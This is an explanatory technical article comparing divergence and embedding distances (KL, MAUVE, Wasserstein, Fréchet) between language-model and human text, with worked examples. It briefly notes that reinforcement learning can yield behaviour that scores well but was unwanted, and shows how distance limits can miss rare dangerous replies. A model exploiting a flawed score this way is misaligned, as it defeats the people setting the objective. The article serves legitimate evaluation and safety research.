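# Semantic and embedding-based distances between model text and human text

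## What is being compared, and what a distance between texts can mean

A distance between model text and human text measures how far a language model's writing departs from what people would write in the same setting. Researchers use such distances to rank text generators, to detect output that has become repetitive or strange, and to limit how much a model's behaviour changes during training. The last use matters for safety because reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher score, can produce behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) examines a popular countermeasure, which lets a system improve on a familiar pattern of behaviour only while it stays near that pattern.

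The result then depends on what "near" means. The usual measure compares the probabilities that two models give to the same words. Alternatives compare what the texts mean, which behaviours they show, or what situations they lead to.

### People, models and stand-ins

The comparison is between two probability distributions over texts. The human distribution, P, gives the probability that people would write each text in a given setting, and the model distribution, Q, gives the probability that a model would produce it. A model generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and a decoding method determines how it picks the next token from its probabilities. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, count the decoding method as part of Q. Common methods discard unlikely tokens, which changes Q, so the same network can have a different Q under each decoding method.

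P is harder to define because people write in many ways. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compared text from seven models with human text in five registers, which are varieties of language tied to a situation, such as conversation or news. The model whose text was closest to human text in one register was often not the closest in another. The study used only human texts from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to keep machine writing out of the human sample.

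Writers differ even within one setting. *What Comes Next?* (2023) therefore treats the variability among human writers as the target, rather than any single human text. There is no settled way to measure that variability. Participants in the study behind *Beyond One Output* (2026) described outputs as "similar" and "diverse" without sharing a definition of either. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog was always named Fido. Choosing a distance formula means deciding whether such stories count as similar.

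The third party is the reference policy, the model or person that a trained system must stay close to. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action given everything so far, and for a language model the actions are tokens. Ideally the reference would be a group of trusted people, but a person can't give the exact probability that they would have written a given sentence. A pretrained model often stands in for people because it has learned to predict human text and can assign a probability to any sentence. The reference is typically the model before fine-tuning, according to Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, and staying close to it also keeps the text fluent. Closeness to this model does not guarantee closeness to the people it stands in for.

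### Four divergences

A divergence is zero when two distributions agree and positive when they do not. The one that dominates language-model training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) ), summed over all texts x.

KL(Q‖P) is calculated by drawing many texts from Q, finding how many times likelier each one is under Q than under P, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats. The order of the two distributions matters because KL(Q‖P) averages over the model's texts and KL(P‖Q) averages over human ones.

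Three related measures come up often. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their even mixture M. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm.

The choice among them matters most for rare events. Suppose people produce some disastrous text one time in a million, and a model produces it one time in a thousand, with all its other probabilities scaled down slightly so that they still sum to one.

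| Divergence | Formula | Range | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P) | Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) ) | 0 to ∞ | 0.006 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) | 0 to 0.69 | 0.0003 |
| Total variation | ½ Σ abs( P(x) − Q(x) ) | 0 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Chi-squared | Σ Q(x)² / P(x) − 1 | 0 to ∞ | 1.0 |

The disaster has become a thousand times more likely. KL multiplies its new frequency, 0.001, by the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 7. Chi-squared multiplies the same frequency by 1,000. The two bounded measures barely change.

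Cohen and colleagues prove that if a system maximises a score under a limit on total variation from a reference policy, it raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the score. This holds even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person, so if the score is flawed, the system uses all the variation it is allowed on the behaviour that the limit was meant to prevent. Unlike a limit on total variation, a finite limit on KL(Q‖P) ensures that any outcome that is impossible under the reference P stays impossible under the system's policy Q.

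### The sum over tokens

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplication: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The KL divergence between a trained model π and a reference model therefore breaks up by position, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) sets out:

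KL(π‖ref) = the expected value, over texts drawn from π, of Σₜ KL( π(· given the tokens before t) ‖ ref(· given the same tokens) ).

The KL divergence between two neural models can't be computed exactly, because there are infinitely many possible texts. A simple estimate draws texts from π and averages the log-ratio. Amini and colleagues point out that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and that it is sometimes negative, which a true KL never is. Their estimator also samples texts, but it computes the divergence at each position exactly over the whole vocabulary, and it is never noisier than the simple estimate.

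The sum grows with length and does not measure meaning, and both properties matter for safety. A 1,000-token reply that differs from the reference by only 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 10 nats, an average log-ratio equivalent to a factor of about 22,000. Swapping "sofa" for "couch" contributes to the total through the same kind of log-ratio as swapping "unsafe" for "safe", and the swap that is less probable under the reference model adds more.

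KL(P‖Q) is also infinite if even one text that people might write has zero probability under the model. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, note that this happens with top-k and nucleus sampling, two decoding methods that set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. KL(P‖Q) gives these methods the worst possible score, even though they usually improve the text. Jensen–Shannon and total variation stay finite here.

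A further obstacle is that nobody knows the probability that people would write a given text, and this is a bigger problem for one direction of the KL divergence than for the other. Ranking models by KL(P‖Q) requires only human texts and each model's probabilities for them. The entropy of human writing (its overall unpredictability) is unknown, but it is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. KL(Q‖P), the direction that a safety constraint uses, requires the probability that people would have written each of the model's texts. A researcher could estimate these probabilities by fitting a second model to a human corpus, but Pimentel and colleagues observe that an evaluation set of one to ten thousand sentences is far too small for a good estimate. Using a large pretrained model is the same workaround with far more data.

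### Mapping the texts first

The alternatives to token probabilities all draw a sample of human texts and a sample of model texts, map each text to something simpler, and compare the two collections of mapped values.

The mapping varies widely. Pillutla and colleagues use a neural network (an encoder) to turn each text into a vector (its embedding). They then group the vectors into clusters and compare how often human and model texts fall into each cluster. Nieth and colleagues count 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and nouns made from verbs. Other researchers assign each text a label. For a system that acts in an environment, the mapped value can be the situation it ends up in. All these methods need only samples, so they can be used without knowing how likely a human is to write a given text.

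The price is whatever the mapping merges. For clusters, Pimentel and colleagues work it out exactly. Every text x belongs to exactly one cluster c, so its probability factors into the probability of the cluster times the probability of the text within the cluster. Put that product into the KL formula, let the logarithm split it, and two terms come out:

KL over texts = KL over clusters + average KL within clusters.

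The average in the last term weights each cluster by its probability under the first distribution. Neither term can be negative, so the cluster distance never exceeds the distance over texts. Differences that lie wholly inside a cluster don't affect the cluster distance.

In an invented example of this loss, someone asks how to get a stain out of a bath, and only four replies are possible. The second reply is dangerous because bleach and ammonia together release toxic gas. An encoder that responds mainly to topic would still put it in the same cluster as the first.

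| Reply | Cluster | People | Careless model | Cautious model | Rephrasing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use bleach, and never add ammonia." | bleach | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.49 |
| "Use bleach, and then add ammonia." | bleach | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| "Scrub it with baking soda." | baking soda | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| "Scrub with some baking soda." | baking soda | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.005 |
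| KL(Q‖P) over the four texts | | 0 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| KL(Q‖P) over the two clusters | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

The careless model gives the dangerous advice 25 times as often as people do. But it recommends bleach exactly as often as they do, half the time, so its cluster distance from people is zero. Its entire distance of 0.64 nats comes from differences within the bleach cluster. The cautious model gives the dangerous advice a fifth as often as people do, yet it has the largest cluster distance of the three. A limit on cluster distance would reject the cautious model and accept the careless one.

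KL over the texts correctly places the careless model farthest from people. But it also places the rephrasing model 0.32 nats from people, half as far as the careless one, for a preference between two sentences that mean the same thing. Using the clusters removes this false alarm, but it also removes the true one, because the clusters group the two bleach replies together. Only a grouping that separates those replies would keep the true alarm without the false one.

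This also applies to mappings other than clustering and to divergences other than KL. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, cite the general rule, the data-processing inequality, which states that no mapping of the texts can increase an f-divergence. All four measures in the first table are f-divergences. Wasserstein and kernel distances are not, and they have their own units, so their sizes can't be meaningfully compared with a KL. The underlying limit still applies to them, because if the mapping gives two distributions the same image, any distance between the images is zero.

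*SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the vector a language model computes at a text's last token is almost surely invertible, which means that different texts get different vectors. If so, the embedding need not lose any information in principle. The loss comes afterwards, when a method averages vectors over a text or merges neighbouring ones into a cluster. Two replies with opposite consequences can end up in the same cluster if their vectors are distinct but close together.

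Pimentel and colleagues tested whether probabilities estimated from clusters track the probabilities that a language model gives to its own texts. They used 5,000 texts from each of several versions of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. The correlation was negative, and a crude model based on five-word sequences did much better. The cluster distance is therefore a poor approximation to KL over texts, and it is safer to treat it as a different quantity. It is more useful than KL over texts for judging the quality of writing, since every divergence they tested correlated more strongly with human ratings when computed over clusters than over texts. For detecting a rare dangerous reply, its usefulness depends on where the cluster boundaries fall.

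### Baselines, and a popular shortcut

Two samples of human text also differ from each other, so the distance between model text and human text is hard to interpret without a human-human baseline. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two non-overlapping sets of 600 human texts from the same register and measured the distance between them. On their kernel distance, the upper end of the range was about 0.0025 in every register. All seven models were farther than that from the human sample in all five registers.

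A baseline of this kind is not a strict floor, since a model's sample can by chance land closer to the human reference text than a second human sample does. The baseline can also fall short of a perfect score. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a MAUVE score of 0.962 between two separate sets of 1,024 real web texts, where identical distributions would score 1.

The choice of baseline can change how a distance is judged. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares the labels that models and people gave to the same material. The total variation distance between a group of models and the human labellers was 0.49, compared with 0.45 between humans and other humans and 0.75 for randomised labels. With a coarser set of labels, these distances fell to 0.32, 0.19 and 0.59 respectively. The data-processing inequality would predict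 such a fall, but the models' excess over the human baseline grew from 0.04 to 0.13. Evidently, much of the human disagreement was over fine distinctions, and it had made it harder to see a difference between models and people on the broad ones.

One widely used score skips the human sample altogether. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a model's texts are to a second, fixed language model R, often GPT-2 Large. For texts of L tokens it is

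exp( −(1/L) × the average of log R(x) over texts x drawn from Q ),

and lower values mean more predictable text. The average of −log R(x) equals the entropy of Q plus KL(Q‖R). A generator can therefore improve its score by moving closer to R or simply by producing less varied text, and the best possible score goes to one that repeats R's single most probable text for ever. Franca and Tong measured 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. A program that cycles through the 400 commonest tokens, and prints the same nonsense every time, scored 19.6. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result with perfectly good prose: when they replaced 1,024 real passages with 1,024 copies of one of them, generative perplexity fell from 14.91 to 6.43.

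## MAUVE: comparing cluster frequencies

Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021. Unlike generative perplexity, it compares a model's texts with a human sample. It compares the cluster frequencies of the two samples and produces one score, which is higher when the samples are more alike. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory and the tests. By then, other researchers were using the score to design decoding methods and tune their settings.

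### From texts to histograms

The default procedure has five steps:

1. Collect about 5,000 human texts and 5,000 model texts. In the main experiment, GPT-2 received the first 35 tokens of a web article and continued it, up to 1,024 tokens. The human sample consisted of the real articles.
2. Run every text through a fixed language model, normally GPT-2 Large, and keep the vector at the last token as the text's embedding.
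3. Pool the vectors from both sides and compress them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most (here, enough to preserve 90% of the variance). Scale each vector to length 1.
4. Group the pooled vectors into k = 500 clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
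5. Work out what share of the human texts and what share of the model texts lies in each cluster.

The output is two histograms, which replace P and Q in the steps that follow. Because the human and model vectors are clustered together, each model tested gets its own set of clusters. MAUVE compares only the overall cluster frequencies and doesn't match a model's continuation with the human continuation of the same article.

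### From histograms to a score

Pillutla and colleagues call it a type I error when a model often writes text that people rarely would, such as a paragraph that repeats itself, and a type II error when it fails to write text that people do write. KL(Q‖P) is large when type I errors are common, and KL(P‖Q) is large when type II errors are common.

Either divergence becomes infinite as soon as one cluster contains texts from only one side. MAUVE avoids this by measuring both histograms against a mixture of the two:

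R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1.

Any cluster that holds a text from either side has a positive share in R, so KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R) are always finite. Each value of λ then gives one point on a curve:

( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) ), with c = 5 by default.

The exponential maps a divergence of zero to 1 and a large divergence to a number near 0. MAUVE is the area under this curve, which a program approximates from a grid of λ values.

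Here is one point for an invented case with three clusters and λ = 0.5:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts, P | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model texts, Q | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mixture, R | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

KL(Q‖R) = 0.45 ln(0.45/0.375) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.125) ≈ 0.0362

KL(P‖R) = 0.30 ln(0.30/0.375) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.125) ≈ 0.0271

The first cluster adds nothing to either divergence because the model and human shares are equal. Multiplying the divergences by −5 and taking exponentials gives the point (0.834, 0.873). The curve ends at (1, 0.459) as λ approaches 0 and R approaches Q, and at (0.568, 1) as λ approaches 1 and R approaches P. The area under the curve is about 0.95, even though the model writes the third kind of text only a quarter as often as people do.

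Mixtures are a natural choice for R because nothing else does better. For any other distribution S,

λ KL(P‖S) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖S) = λ KL(P‖R) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖R) + KL(R‖S).

The last term is zero when S equals R and positive otherwise, so no distribution can be closer to both P and Q than the mixture is. The curve's end points give KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P), and the average of the two divergences at λ = 0.5 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

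The constant c spreads out the scores. If the two samples share no clusters, the area is 0.5 with c = 1, which looks like a decent score, but 1/252, or about 0.004, with c = 5. Pillutla and colleagues argue that c does not affect the ranking of models, because the exponential always falls as the divergence rises. This is enough to fix the ranking when one model's curve lies entirely above another's, but not when the curves cross.

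The curves do cross in practice. The smallest version of Grover, a model that writes news articles, scores 0.700 with ancestral sampling, which draws each token from the model's full distribution, and 0.701 with nucleus sampling. The curves show that ancestral sampling produces more degenerate text, while nucleus sampling leaves out more of what people write. A single score does not show this difference, which is important for a safety constraint. A model that never writes the abuse found in a human corpus commits a type II error, which lowers its MAUVE score just as producing a new kind of abuse would.

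### The 2021 validation

Pillutla and colleagues first checked whether MAUVE scores matched what researchers already knew about GPT-2. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, tends to repeat itself, and nucleus sampling usually reads better than ancestral sampling. For the largest GPT-2, the scores were 0.02 for greedy decoding, 0.88 for ancestral sampling and 0.94 for nucleus sampling. Under nucleus sampling, the score also rose with model size, from 0.878 for the smallest model to 0.940 for the largest.

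They also built a decoder to game generative perplexity. It picks the first 15% of the tokens at random, then chooses each later token to keep the text's overall perplexity as close as possible to that of human writing. The resulting gibberish had a generative perplexity within 0.05 of the human value but a MAUVE score of 0.06.

The human study covered human text and eight model settings: four sizes of GPT-2, each with ancestral and nucleus sampling. The 214 crowd workers saw two continuations of the same opening, each cut at 256 tokens, and chose which was more interesting, more sensible and more likely to be written by a person. Each of the 36 pairs among the nine sources received 90 ratings. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each item from pairwise comparisons, turned the choices into one score per source. The rank correlation between MAUVE and these scores was 0.952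 for seeming human, 0.857 for being sensible and 0.810 for being interesting. For generative perplexity, the correlations were 0.810, 0.738 and 0.643, respectively.

The eight settings form 28 pairs, and a rank correlation of 0.952 means that MAUVE and the judges ordered two of those pairs differently, both made up of neighbours in the ranking. One more such swap would have lowered the correlation to 0.929. The judges' fitted scores also imply only a weak preference for human text over text from the best GPT-2 setting. They would choose the human text about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

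Trained classifiers can detect differences between human and machine text even when the MAUVE score is high. On news articles, MAUVE's rank correlation with the accuracy of a classifier that separates the two was 0.956. But for stories by a medium-sized GPT-2 with nucleus sampling, MAUVE was 0.920, and a simple classifier on top of GPT-2 Large labelled 69% of texts correctly.

### Other estimators

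By default, the 2023 version adds half a text to each cluster's count, for both model and human text, before computing the shares, so that no share is zero. This smoothing left the ranking of GPT-2 settings unchanged but raised the scores. Pillutla and colleagues also adopted a stricter test against the human judgments. They shifted each setting's score up or down by one standard deviation, in whatever combination gave the lowest rank correlation. In this worst case, MAUVE's correlation with judgments of how human the text seemed was 0.857, against 0.810 for generative perplexity. For judgments of how sensible it was, the correlations were 0.762 and 0.738. These margins are small for a comparison of only eight settings.

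The larger change was to try estimators that need no clusters. They start from the same embeddings, and most of them estimate how much likelier a given text is under P than under Q:

- The nearest-neighbour estimator finds the texts closest to it in the pooled sample. If the samples are equally large and eight of the ten nearest texts are human, it takes the ratio to be four.
- A kernel density estimator replaces the count with a smooth weighting by distance.
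- The classifier estimator trains a logistic regression to tell human from model embeddings and converts its predicted odds into the ratio.
- The Gaussian estimator fits a multivariate bell curve to each side and compares the two curves.

At their best settings, all of them ranked the models much as clustering did, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 1, and all had a rank correlation of at least 0.857 with the judges on the worst-case test. But the nearest-neighbour method worked only after compression to fewer than 50 dimensions, and the Gaussian method deteriorated sharply at 100. The classifier method did not reproduce the judges' preference for the smallest GPT-2 over the medium one with ancestral sampling. Pillutla and colleagues therefore still recommend clustering, which takes little computation and needs little tuning.

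Kornhardt and colleagues later generated new texts from the same eight settings and compared their MAUVE scores with the original human judgments. They got the same worst-case figure of 0.857 on texts of 1,024 tokens, and 0.881 on texts of 256 tokens, the length the judges had seen. The result was therefore replicated, but it has still been tested against only one set of judges and one family of models.

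### Why it works

The 2021 paper attributes MAUVE's success to the divergence curve. Pimentel and colleagues tested that explanation by changing the divergence and the clusters separately. They used 5,000 human web texts and 5,000 texts from each of the same eight GPT-2 settings, this time giving the model the first ten words of each article. They computed KL in each direction, the exponential of KL(P‖Q), Jensen–Shannon divergence and MAUVE's area. They computed each measure once using the frequencies of 500 clusters of GPT-2 XL embeddings as probabilities, and once using probabilities from models of five-word sequences. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds and compared the results with the human judgments collected in 2021.

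Clustering improved every measure's agreement with the judges. When computed over clusters, KL(Q‖P) and Jensen–Shannon divergence both agreed with the judges slightly better than MAUVE's area under the curve did. The score's success therefore comes from the clustering rather than the curve.

Clusters also do not work by approximating the probabilities of texts. The earlier finding that cluster-based probabilities correlate negatively with a model's true probabilities held for all four sizes of GPT-2. In that test, each text's estimated probability was the frequency of its whole cluster. A common type of article can contain many texts that are each extremely improbable, if only because they are long, so there is little reason to expect the two numbers to agree.

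Pillutla and colleagues accept that the choice of divergence matters little. In their tests, total variation and chi-squared versions ranked the settings almost exactly as the default did. They dispute the importance of clustering, because estimators without clusters work nearly as well. They think the embedding matters most. Even averaged word vectors from GloVe, which predates modern language models and ignores word order, correlated with the judges' assessments at least as well as GPT-2 embeddings did, with a worst-case correlation of 0.928. Similarity measures based on shared strings of words reached at most 0.5.

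The two accounts are compatible. Pimentel and colleagues compared clustered embeddings with word strings, so their experiment could not separate the effect of clustering from that of embedding. Later tests separated the two and suggest that the embedding matters more. What the embedding captures, and whether that includes anything relevant to safety, is a separate question.

In one of the failed alternatives, Pillutla and colleagues computed the curve from token probabilities and used GPT-2 XL as a stand-in for people, as a safety constraint does with its reference policy. This version's worst-case correlation with the judges was 0.371, and it rated ancestral sampling above nucleus sampling. That ranking is almost inevitable under the formula, because when GPT-2 XL generates text by ancestral sampling, the model distribution and the supposed human distribution are identical. It therefore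 gets a perfect score, even though the judges preferred the same model with nucleus sampling.

The choice of divergence can matter, even though it made little difference among eight GPT-2 settings that differed in general prose quality. The earlier example of a disaster that becomes a thousand times more likely is a different kind of test. Even if the encoder worked perfectly and gave the disastrous text its own cluster, MAUVE would still be above 0.9998.

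This happens because the mixture R always contains a share of Q, so Q/R can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 at the midpoint, whereas Q/P is 1,000. Using the mixture keeps the score finite but also removes almost all of the signal from the disasters. The same is true of the chi-squared version, which also measures distance from the mixture. In practice the signal would be even weaker. At one disaster per thousand texts, a sample of 5,000 would contain about five, and k-means would be unlikely to give them their own cluster.

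### Scores that move with the settings

The details of the procedure change the score but have little effect on the ranking of models. In the 2021 tests, varying the number of clusters, k, from 100 to 5,000 barely changed the order of the GPT-2 settings. With fewer than 100 clusters, every setting scored close to 1, and with more than 2,000, every setting scored close to 0. Figures from Pillutla and colleagues and their 2023 follow-up show that the smoothing and the encoder also change the score. RoBERTa, another language model, processed only the first 256 tokens of each text here.

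| GPT-2 size and decoding | 2021 default | With smoothing | RoBERTa embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ancestral | 0.589 | 0.655 | 0.174 |
| Medium, ancestral | 0.373 | 0.446 | 0.292 |
| XL, greedy | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.170 |
| XL, nucleus | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.947 |

RoBERTa reverses the order of the first two rows. It also makes the looping text in the third row look ten times better.

Sample size has a similar effect. Kornhardt and colleagues took 25,000 texts from a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in repeated passes instead of writing it token by token, and 25,000 held-out human texts from the same source as its training data. They computed MAUVE on subsets of 500 to 25,000 texts per side, with 50 to 2,500 clusters. Under the common rule of one cluster for every ten texts, the model's score fell as the sample grew and had not stabilized at 5,000 texts. When they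 compared two sets of human texts with a fixed number of clusters, the score rose towards 1 as the sample grew.

Two effects explain these movements. Finer clusters separate texts that coarse ones merge, which exposes more of the real difference and lowers the score. Fewer texts per cluster make the counts noisier, which also lowers the score, even when there is no real difference to find. The 2023 paper proves a bound on the average error of a closely related summary of the curve. For a well-chosen set of clusters, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is at most of the order

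√(k/n) + k/n + 1/k,

where n is the number of texts per side. The first two terms come from counting and the last from the coarseness of the clusters, so adding clusters reduces one source of error and increases the other.

Counting noise lowers the MAUVE score noticeably even when both samples come from the same distribution. In that case, at λ = 0.5, each of the two KL divergences averages roughly k/(4n) for k clusters and n texts per side. With 500 clusters and 5,000 texts per side, that is 0.025 nats, which puts the midpoint of the curve at about (0.88, 0.88) and the area under it at about 0.97. Kornhardt and colleagues measured almost exactly this value, 0.970, when they compared two separate sets of 5,000 real web texts. Noise alone can therefore account for the gap between the human-human baseline and a perfect score.

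The noise depends only on the ratio of clusters to texts. As the sample grows, the baseline should stay near 0.97 with one cluster per ten texts and approach 1 with a fixed number of clusters. Kornhardt and colleagues report both patterns for human text. Under the one-in-ten rule, a model's score keeps falling as the sample grows because the finer clusters reveal more real differences while the noise stays constant.

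A MAUVE score depends on the sample size, the number of clusters, the smoothing, the encoder and the length of the texts. This does little harm when ranking models in a single experiment, but a safety rule such as "keep MAUVE above 0.9" has no definite meaning until someone fixes these settings and measures the human-human baseline under the same conditions.

### The ends of the scale, and chat models

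GPT-2 and Grover are 2019 models that continue a text instead of answering a request, so applying MAUVE to a current chat model means extrapolating from them. The score also changes little near either end of its range.

MAUVE scores leave very little room to rank models better than GPT-2. In tests by Kornhardt and colleagues, the largest GPT-2 with nucleus sampling scored 0.961 on web texts of up to 256 tokens, compared with a baseline of 0.970 for two human samples of that length. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from different collections of web text. Small defects also barely change scores near the top of the scale. Shuffling 1% of the words in the human texts lowered the score from 0.9702 to 0.9701, and shuffling 5% lowered it only to 0.953.

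MAUVE stops falling once the two samples occupy separate clusters. With greedy decoding, the smallest Grover model ended 52% of its articles in a repetition loop and the largest ended 32% that way, but both scored 0.005, just above the minimum of 0.004. The embedding affects how soon a model reaches this minimum. Some researchers average the vectors of all tokens instead of keeping only the last, partly because the last vector hardly responds to changes early in a text. When Kornhardt and colleagues inserted a meaningless marker into human texts, one for every ten words, MAUVE with averaged vectors fell to 0.06. Inserting ten times as many lowered it only to 0.01.

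A chat model could score at either extreme. If its answers resemble the human sample in topic and register, the score may sit at the noise ceiling whatever else is wrong with them. If it has a recognisable house style, its answers may fill clusters of their own, and the score will then be close to zero even if the style is harmless. The ceiling is easier to fix, because a larger sample raises it. With 50,000 texts per side and the same 500 clusters, the noise calculation puts the baseline above 0.999, which leaves room to detect smaller differences. More texts don't help when the score is near zero, because cluster frequencies don't measure how far apart two clusters are.

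## Wasserstein, Fréchet and kernel distances between embeddings

Wasserstein, Fréchet and kernel distances use the positions of the embeddings themselves. MAUVE gives the minimum score to any model whose texts share no clusters with human texts. A distance based on positions can still be smaller for a model whose texts lie just outside the human ones than for one whose texts lie far away.

### Moving one sample onto the other

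A transport plan states how much probability to move from each point of one distribution to each point of the other. It must take from every point exactly the probability that P has there and deliver exactly what Q has. The cost of a plan is the total of probability times distance moved, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W₁(P, Q) = the minimum, over plans π, of Σ π(x, y) · ‖x − y‖.

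A second version, W₂, squares each distance and takes the square root of the final total.

Suppose an encoder gave each text a single number, with three human texts at 1, 2 and 4 and three model texts at 2, 3 and 7. Each text has a third of its set's probability. In one dimension, sorting both lists and pairing them in order gives an optimal transport plan, so 1 goes to 2, 2 goes to 3 and 4 goes to 7. The moves have lengths 1, 1 and 3, so W₁ = 5/3. Their squares add up to 11, so W₂ = √(11/3), or about 1.91. If the last model text were at 70 instead of 7, W₁ would rise to 68/3, but the bin heights of a histogram with a separate bin for that text would stay the same.

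W₁ also has a second definition, its dual form, which gives the same number:

W₁(P, Q) = the maximum, over functions f, of (average of f over Q − average of f over P),

where f can be any function whose value changes by no more than the distance between two points. In the example, f(x) = x achieves the maximum. The model texts average 4 and the human texts average 7/3, a gap of 5/3.

The dual form makes W₁ attractive for safety. If a harm score changes by at most L per unit of embedding distance, the model's average harm can exceed the human average by at most L · W₁. This holds for every such score, including ones nobody has thought of yet. However, real harms may not change smoothly with embedding distance, in which case the bound would not apply.

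The four replies about the bath stain show how much depends on L. Suppose an encoder places the two bleach replies 0.1 units apart, the two baking-soda replies 0.1 units apart, and each bleach reply 1 unit from each baking-soda reply.

| Model | Cheapest move from the human distribution | W₁ | Change in dangerous advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.24 of the probability, over 0.1 | 0.024 | +0.24 |
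| Rephrasing | 0.245 of the probability, over 0.1 | 0.0245 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.4 of the probability, over 1 | 0.4 | −0.008 |

Unlike the cluster distance, W₁ is above zero for the careless model, but it is almost the same for the harmless rephrasing model. The cautious model is again the farthest from people. Harm jumps from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 here, so L is 10. Guaranteeing that dangerous advice rises by at most one percentage point would require a W₁ limit of 0.001, which all three models exceed.

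### Estimating the distance in many dimensions

Embeddings have more than one coordinate (1,280 for GPT-2 Large), so sorting no longer works. With 5,000 texts per side, an exact solver has to handle 25 million pairs, and its running time grows roughly with the cube of the sample size.

Estimating a Wasserstein distance from samples introduces an error that more computing power does not remove. Two samples from the same distribution never coincide, so each point must be matched to a different point, and in a space with many dimensions even the nearest one is usually far away. The estimate is therefore too high when the true distance is zero, and it falls slowly as the samples grow. *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the rate, which Dudley proved in 1969. For n texts in d dimensions, the error is of order n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many texts,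 or 1,024 times as many for d = 10. Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so this rate may be too pessimistic for them. Even so, a raw Wasserstein distance means little without the distance between two sets of human texts of the same sample size as a baseline.

A poor estimate of W₂ can still rank models. Pillutla and colleagues computed the squared W₂ directly from embeddings for the eight GPT-2 settings that people had judged. The worst-case rank correlation between this distance and people's ratings of how human the texts seemed was 0.810, compared with 0.857 for MAUVE. The correlation was also 0.810 when they first replaced each text's embedding with its cluster centre.

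### The Fréchet distance

One remedy is to replace each cloud of embeddings with a multivariate bell curve (a Gaussian) that has the same mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. W₂ between two Gaussians has an exact formula:

Fréchet² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + trace( Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½ ).

In one dimension, this distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For the six texts above, it gives 3.61, close to the true squared W₂ of 3.67. The slowest step is a matrix square root, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of coordinates but not with the number of texts. This distance is the dominant way to evaluate image generators, where it is called FID.

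The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so it misses any other difference between the distributions. If half the human texts lie at −1 and half at +1, and the model's texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the Fréchet distance is zero. Yet many of the model's texts lie between −1 and +1, where there are no human texts, and the true W₂ is 0.64.

The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate because it has about 820,000 distinct entries for 1,280 coordinates. Franca and Tong used 1,024 texts per side, which is too few to show any variation in some directions. Five of their twelve trained generators had Fréchet distances between 371.5 and 372.2, although their MAUVE scores ranged from 0.609 to 0.925. Much of those distances is probably sampling error.

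On the eight GPT-2 settings, the Fréchet distance did as well as MAUVE, with a worst-case correlation of 0.857. But it failed another test by Pillutla and colleagues. Long passages from GPT-2 tend to wander off topic, so quality should fall with length, but the Fréchet distance showed it improving. The Gaussian assumption can't be the whole explanation, because MAUVE's Gaussian estimator got the trend right.

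### Sinkhorn smoothing

Another remedy keeps the individual texts but blurs the plan. Entropic regularisation chooses the plan π that minimises

Σ π(x, y) · c(x, y) + ε · KL(π ‖ P × Q),

where c is the cost of a move and P × Q is the plan that pairs texts at random. A larger ε pushes the plan towards random pairing. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds this plan by simple arithmetic. It starts with a table that has a row for each human text and a column for each model text, and gives each pair the weight exp(−c/ε). It then rescales the rows to match the human probabilities and the columns to match the model's, and repeats until both fit. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of pairs.

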